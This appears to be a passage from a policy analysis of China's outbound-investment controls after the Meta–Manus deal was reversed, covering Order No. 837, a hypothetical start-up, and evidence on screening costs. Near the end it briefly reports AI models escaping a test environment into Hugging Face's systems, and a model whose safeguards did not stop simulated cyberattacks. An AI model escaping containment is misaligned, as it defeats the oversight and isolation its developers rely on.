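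Much less is known about what stayed with Meta. The one-sentence order does not mention source code, and Manus's notices to users deal only with user data. Meta's engineers had months in which they could have read the code, talked to its authors and learned which designs had failed. Zhou describes Manus's main value as its algorithms, its system architecture and its methods for making several AI models work together. An experienced engineer could remember much of this without keeping any files.

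Deutscher reports that after the deal collapsed, Meta put more effort into its own agents and released an app called Muse. This does not show that Meta used anything from Manus, since Meta had good reason to build an agent and enough engineers to do it alone. But reversing the sale could not undo whatever Meta had already learned from Manus. If Muse did benefit from that knowledge, Chinese officials would find it almost impossible to prove, and the order contains no public restriction on what Meta's staff may work on.

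### Order No. 837

China acted against Manus only after the company had moved and Meta had bought it. State Council Order No. 837, a regulation on outbound investment in force since 1 July 2026, lets officials intervene when a company first moves its assets abroad.

The State Council approved the order on 17 April, ten days before the Manus decision but after the inquiry had begun. Officials from the justice ministry, the NDRC and MOFCOM said that ministry-level rules no longer met the country's needs. Those rules mostly let officials demand corrections or withhold benefits, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*.

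Freshfields' *PRC’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) explains the main changes. The order covers individuals in China as well as companies. Under Article 2, putting Chinese technology, intellectual property or data into a foreign holding company counts as an outbound investment, even if no money leaves China. The order can therefore apply to founders who restructure their own company on paper.

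Article 13 repeats the existing bans on exporting controlled technology and data, and extends them to indirect methods. It lists sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across the border and arranging training. It applies even when nobody buys shares.

Article 15 creates a security review for outbound investments that "affect or may affect national security". The NDRC and MOFCOM run it with other departments. They can examine the initial investment and later transfers or sales of the foreign assets, and they can reject a deal or unwind one that has closed. The ministries have not yet set thresholds, deadlines or procedures, so companies cannot tell which deals they have to submit.

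An investor who refuses to give up a prohibited investment faces a fine of 0.5 to 1 per cent of the amount invested. Fines for failing to file start at 0.1 per cent. If officials had applied the order to Manus's move and treated its reported valuation of about $500 million in the spring of 2025 as the amount invested, the maximum fine would have been only about $5 million, or 0.25 per cent of the price Meta paid a few months later.

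The other penalties are more serious. Officials can order the investor to dispose of the assets and ban it from investing abroad for up to three years, according to a guide by Zhong Lun. Directors, lawyers, compliance officers and finance staff can be fined personally, and the worst cases can lead to prosecution. The penalties do not apply directly to foreign buyers, Freshfields notes, but a buyer could still lose the company it bought, as Meta did.

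### Relocating a company today

Suppose Tarn is a Chinese company that transcribes calls in Chinese and wants to move to Singapore, as Manus did. Its founders plan to set up a parent company there, transfer the technology and most of the 40 staff, and sell to an American buyer in two years.

| Step | Likely requirement | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The founders give Tarn's intellectual property to the Singapore parent | Outbound investment procedures, and a security review if the move may affect national security | The procedure for individual founders, and which companies need a review |
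| Tarn sends the transcription code | An export licence, if Tarn designed the model specifically for Chinese | Whether a model for several languages would count |
| Tarn sends the speaker-recognition code | Registration under Announcement No. 48 | Whether the final catalogue will require a licence |
| Engineers move and train new colleagues | Permission to transfer any controlled technology they teach | Whether Article 13 covers an engineer who resigns and moves alone |
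| Tarn sends the recordings and voice prints | A data security assessment, because they cover 200,000 people | Whether officials would accept that the export is necessary |
| The founders sell the Singapore parent | Possibly an outbound review of the sale, and an investment review of the purchase | Whether founders who have emigrated still count as investors in China |

The need for a licence to export the transcription code could stop the plan early. Tarn is in a worse position than Manus because the export catalogue already covers speech recognition designed for Chinese. The founders would have to apply before holding substantive talks with the new parent company, even though they would own that company themselves.

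If the founders moved first and dealt with the paperwork later, Tarn's records would have a gap that any careful buyer would find, since Freshfields advises buyers to check before signing whether earlier moves out of China needed clearance and received it. The buyer could then demand a lower price or abandon the deal. Waiting would not solve the problem either, because Article 15 covers sales of assets that were already abroad.

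If the founders obtained every approval, their position would be stronger than Manus's. Zhong Lun's theory treats assets as Chinese because they left without permission, so it would not apply to assets that left lawfully. But even after approving the move to Singapore, officials could object to the sale itself under Article 15, or treat Tarn as a continuing Chinese project under the broader interpretation of the Manus order.

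Tarn could avoid much of this by staying under Chinese control. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, argues that AI companies may still go abroad. Zhong Lun similarly says that Chinese AI companies can accept foreign money and license technology as long as they keep control of their ownership and key technologies. Tarn could therefore open a sales office in Singapore, sell its transcription service online and take a minority investment from the American company. The founders would keep a business with foreign customers but would have to give up the sale they had planned the move for.

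## What the controls achieve and what they cost

If Tarn's founders have to give up a foreign sale, their loss is much easier to identify than their country's gain. Economists have measured the costs of such controls more often than the benefits, and mostly in industries other than AI.

### Keeping a capability at home

Kateeva, an American start-up founded by MIT-trained scientists in 2008, is an example of what officials want to prevent. It made printers used to manufacture television and phone screens. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) describes how Chinese investors led an $88 million funding round in 2016 and gained more control in 2019. The founders and senior engineers began to leave, and manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China.

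An American veto of Kateeva's Chinese funding in 2016 might have kept the technology in the United States, but it might also have ruined the company. Kateeva probably needed the money because American venture investors had become less willing to fund expensive hardware. If it had gone bankrupt, its engineers could have left as easily as they could under a foreign owner.

Manus found other investors and plans to hire in China again, so China recovered part of a capability it had lost. But Manus was growing unusually fast. A government that blocks the sale of an ordinary start-up like Tarn needs to consider who will fund it instead.

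### How much a blocked sale withholds

Foreign investors learn from the companies they back. In *Fencing off Silicon Valley*, Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2024) studied foreign corporations' investments in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. After an investment, patenting in the start-up's field rose in the investor's home country. Chinese investments had two to three times the average effect.

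Knowledge also flows to the United States. Qiu found in *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers* that after a foreign start-up's first American venture deal, American organisations became 18 per cent more likely to cite its existing patents. Chinese officials therefore had some reason to expect Meta to learn from Manus. These studies probably understate what a buyer learns, because a buyer gets more access than a minority investor and much AI know-how never appears in a patent.

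Some evidence also suggests that screening reduces this learning. A 2018 reform let CFIUS review smaller investments, including venture capital. Before the reform, American biotech start-ups and Chinese ones with the same Chinese investors tended to make progress on similar treatments together. Afterwards the link weakened and the Chinese start-ups fell further behind, according to Paine and colleagues.

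AI companies have less time to benefit from such a lead than drug developers do. A blocked sale withholds a technology only until the buyer can get something as good elsewhere. If Tarn's buyer could build a comparable speech model in eight months or download one in six, the block would delay the buyer by at most six months.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a more recent test that found a larger gap on cyberattacks. British and American government testers set Kimi K3, an openly released Chinese model, to attack a simulated company network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A foreign buyer would still gain something from the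 best closed models, but anyone can already download a less capable model like Kimi K3.

While the sale of Manus was in doubt, attention shifted to OpenClaw, a competing open-source agent, and OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator to lead its own work on personal agents, according to China Money Network. American companies could still build agents even if China's order kept Manus's team, customers and unpublished methods from Meta.

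Blocking a transfer keeps more from a foreign buyer when the asset is secret and slow to reproduce. A competitor might need years to collect 200,000 hours of recorded calls like Tarn's, even if it could match the transcription model within months.

Denying a technology to a rival can also push it to develop its own. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that Chinese companies under American export restrictions replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from other countries. Another study, cited by the think tank CEPA, found that American controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that chip controls limit China's access in the short term but strengthen its push for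 self-sufficiency. Denying a rival ordinary AI software probably gains even less time than denying it chips, because chip factories take years to build.

### Bargaining power

The controls have given governments some leverage. China's power to refuse an export licence helped ByteDance keep the TikTok algorithm. The Dutch minister suspended the order against Nexperia after China stopped exports from the company's factory. In both cases, the other side urgently needed something that China controlled. A small country that blocks the sale of a company like Tarn would rarely have that advantage.

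Using this power also encourages others to find ways around it. When Anthropic shut down two models in June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading AI developer to protect themselves partly by using models with downloadable weights. Chinese companies now lead in such models, so American restrictions may send customers to them.

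### Effects on start-up funding

Investors in start-ups usually make their money when a company is sold or lists on a stock exchange. Suppose an investor puts $5 million into each of ten start-ups like Tarn and gets 60 per cent of each. Nine fail and one sells for $100 million, so the investor receives $60 million for the $50 million invested. If losing foreign bidders cuts the price to $80 million, the investor receives $48 million and would have done better not to fund any of the ten.

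Three studies have looked for this effect. *Shielding or Stifling?* (He, Huang and Jia, 2025) examined blocked sales in the United States. *Investment Screening and Venture Capital* (Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2025) examined screening in Europe. Fiona Paine studied the 2018 American reform, and Paine and colleagues summarise that work.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
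| He and colleagues | 2,118 venture-backed American start-ups, and 12 deals that were blocked or abandoned during CFIUS review, 2008–2017 | Start-ups in industries with a blocked deal, and similar start-ups in other sensitive industries | About 18 per cent fewer patents, for about three years |
| Eichenauer and colleagues | Cross-border venture deals in Europe, 2007–2022 | Screened and unscreened sectors, across countries and over time | About 2,000 deals lost, against 7,200 that went ahead in screened sectors |
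| Paine | Venture-funded start-ups in the United States, before and after the 2018 reform | Industries the reform covered, and other industries | Chinese funds backed 39 per cent fewer start-ups, and 10 per cent fewer start-ups got venture funding at all |

The study by He and colleagues is the closest evidence on what happens when the sale of an AI company is blocked, but most of the start-ups in it had not had a deal blocked themselves. The start-ups' patenting fell most, by about 26 per cent, in the fields they knew best. They moved into less familiar fields, where the quality of their patents did not immediately improve.

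The industry categories in that study are broad, so some start-ups may have had little in common with the company in the blocked deal. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, since many developers keep their methods secret or publish them. The finding that investors and founders react to other companies' blocked deals probably applies to AI, but the 18 per cent figure may not.

Paine's results suggest that the reform had effects well beyond Chinese investment. Chinese investors had taken part in about 10 per cent of funding rounds, so a 39 per cent cut by them would directly affect only about 4 per cent of rounds. But American funds that had invested alongside Chinese ones also cut back, by about 29 per cent compared with their investments outside the United States. One reason was that Chinese investors had helped start-ups enter the Chinese market. An AI company with no plans to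 sell in China would therefore lose less.

In Europe, Eichenauer and colleagues attribute much of the decline to uncertainty and legal costs, because governments prohibited only about 1 per cent of deals after screening. They mention an Austrian maker of children's electric toothbrushes that had to go through screening when a Japanese company bought it. However, their estimate of 2,000 lost deals also includes some that officials meant to deter, and they cannot separate these from the harmless ones. Their main analysis also leaves out the pandemic years, when the number of screened sectors rose most.

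Screening need not discourage every foreign buyer. *Selective Scrutiny*, an analysis of technology acquisitions from 2013 to 2023, found that Chinese companies sharply reduced their purchases in the United States after the 2018 reform, but found no similar fall among buyers from allied countries. An American start-up with a Japanese bidder may therefore lose little. China's rules, however, apply to buyers from every country.

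Whether the benefits justify these costs depends on how much damage leaks would do. In the model by Akcigit and colleagues, the United States should make foreign corporate investment more expensive if leaks cause security damage equivalent to 2.3 per cent of GDP, a figure based on past spending on nuclear deterrence. If the damage is much smaller, the best policy in the model is to make such investment easier. Nobody has measured the actual damage, so the model can support either policy.

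### Effects on research spending

Most of the evidence on whether export controls harm innovation comes from chip companies. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher examined the 30 companies in a leading semiconductor share index. He used their statements to investors to identify which had been affected by the controls, then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls.

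After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, affected companies increased research spending by 68 per cent and unaffected companies by 27 per cent. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, both groups increased research spending by about 30 per cent.

These figures do not show that controls encourage research. Schumacher points out that the companies affected in 2022 were also the ones selling into the AI boom, so they might have spent even more without the controls. The index also dates from September 2024, so it leaves out companies that had shrunk and dropped out by then.

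Crosignani and colleagues found that when the government restricted exports to particular Chinese companies, the shares of those companies' American suppliers fell by 2.5 per cent more than expected, a total loss of $130 billion in market value. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell, and they did not find replacement customers in the United States or friendly countries within three years. But their capital spending did not fall significantly. The two studies are compatible, because a profitable company can lose sales and keep investing while demand for its other products grows.

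Neither study is very relevant to blocked company sales, because a chipmaker under export controls loses customers, while Tarn could keep all its customers and lose only a buyer for its shares. The chip studies are more relevant to China's proposed licences for AI models, although those licences would not restrict online services.

Models of complete separation produce much larger estimates. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year after a full cutoff of trade with China. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) projects that cutting the United States off from foreign science would reduce the productivity of its AI innovation by more than half. These are useful warnings about a much harsher policy, but rules on company sales do not restrict published science.

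### Chinese start-ups since the Manus order

Well-known Chinese AI companies were able to raise a great deal of money at home in 2026. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reported in October that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing. Venture funding in China reached $16.5 billion in the first quarter, according to DIGITIMES, but that figure predates the Manus order and includes sectors other than AI. Neither figure shows whether foreign investors have pulled out.

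Evidence about founders' decisions is mostly anecdotal. DIGITIMES reported in April that many founders were setting up their companies abroad from the first day so that they would have no Chinese company to move later. Yang and Osawa report in *Moonshot AI and Other Chinese Firms Weigh Corporate Overhaul* that Moonshot and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai were instead considering replacing their partly foreign structures with Chinese ones.

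Both reports may be right. A new founder has little to move, but an established company may want to list its shares, which requires approval from China's securities regulator. According to Yang and Osawa, the regulator had signalled that it was less likely to approve listings by local companies incorporated abroad. A Chinese corporate structure could also make it harder for these companies to raise foreign money.

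*Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a Financial Times commentary carried by CNA, says that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. Some of the founders who stay in China would therefore have stayed without the Manus order or any other controls.

Government money may replace some of the private funding that start-ups lose. Chen, Gong and Li (2022), in *Coming to the Rescue*, found that during the US–China trade war, independent Chinese venture funds invested less in the industries most exposed to it, partly because successful exits had become less likely. Government funds did not cut back. If fewer start-ups are sold abroad, China may have as many AI start-ups as before, but officials would have more say in which ones survive.

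### The argument over vague rules

Chinese officials, and lawyers who defend the Manus order, say the controls leave room for most international business. According to Asia Times, Beijing said on 2 April 2026 that it supported cross-border operations that follow Chinese law and the proper procedures.

Investors object that following the procedures may not be enough. RSIS (2026) reads the Manus order as a sign that officials will also ask whether a deal transfers strategic capability, even when the paperwork is in order. The order was hard to predict, even for specialists. After Meta announced the purchase, Fu Fangjian, a finance professor at Singapore Management University, said China did not appear intent on restricting AI companies' expansion abroad, according to the university. Four months later, China ordered the parties to undo the deal.

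Officials can reply that precise rules are easy to avoid. If a licence is compulsory for models with at least 2 trillion parameters, a developer can build one just below that size. Investors can accept some discretion and still ask officials to explain their decisions afterwards. If officials had published a short reason for the Manus order, other founders would have known whether the problem was the unlicensed move, the American buyer or the technology.

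Smaller countries have different worries. Singapore has announced S$1 billion ($789 million) to grow start-ups, particularly in AI, according to DIGITIMES. But foreign buyers may be wary of other Chinese-founded companies there, because moving to Singapore did not free Manus from China's controls.

These countries also depend on foreign models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems, and that the cost of staying at the frontier at least doubles each year. Blocking the sale of a local start-up would not give a small country the money to catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend running models on domestic computers, sharing resources with neighbouring countries and negotiating guaranteed access to foreign models.

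American officials could object that they cannot promise access to a model that may later prove dangerous. A guarantee could still require notice before a shutdown and temporarily protect access for hospitals and power companies. The second letter to Anthropic made similar exceptions for American operators of critical infrastructure.

### Effects on AI safety

China's October draft has preventing misuse as one of its stated aims, but it would still let companies publish large models under an automatic licence. In the government tests of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Criminals can download its weights without buying any part of Moonshot.

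A change of owner can still affect safety. A buyer could dismiss the staff who test Tarn's models or sell its speaker recognition to customers the founders had refused. Officials could require the buyer to keep the safety team and the customer restrictions. But a national security review focuses on danger to the reviewing country, so officials might overlook a buyer who planned to use the technology against people elsewhere.

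Other serious risks have little to do with foreign ownership. Rules on foreign sales would not have prevented the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which several of its models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Woodward and Rogoyski blame weak isolation and argue that regulators pay too little attention to how companies deploy models.

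The best safety argument for the controls is that they can delay misuse. If criminals have to wait six more months for a model that is good at hacking, software companies can use that time to fix the flaws it finds. This works only if the people fixing the software get access first, and a ban on all foreign users would shut out many of them.

The controls could also help governments enforce an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the American deemed-export rule as a precedent for controlling dangerous AI research. Officials who already license model weights and track changes of ownership would have some of the records and experience needed to enforce such an agreement.

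But the United States and China currently use their controls mainly against each other. Abiri argues that governments that give up safety rules to win the AI race gain only a brief lead and make everyone less safe. Controls on sales are a form of regulation, but a government that uses them to protect its lead may be as reluctant to slow AI development at home as one that gives up safety rules.

The controls also reduce contact between researchers. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes the Manus order as a blow to technical exchange between China and the United States. China's requirement that specialists get approval to travel could also keep them away from safety meetings abroad. Both governments could exempt safety work from these limits, starting with methods for preventing accidents, which a rival could use without gaining much of an advantage.
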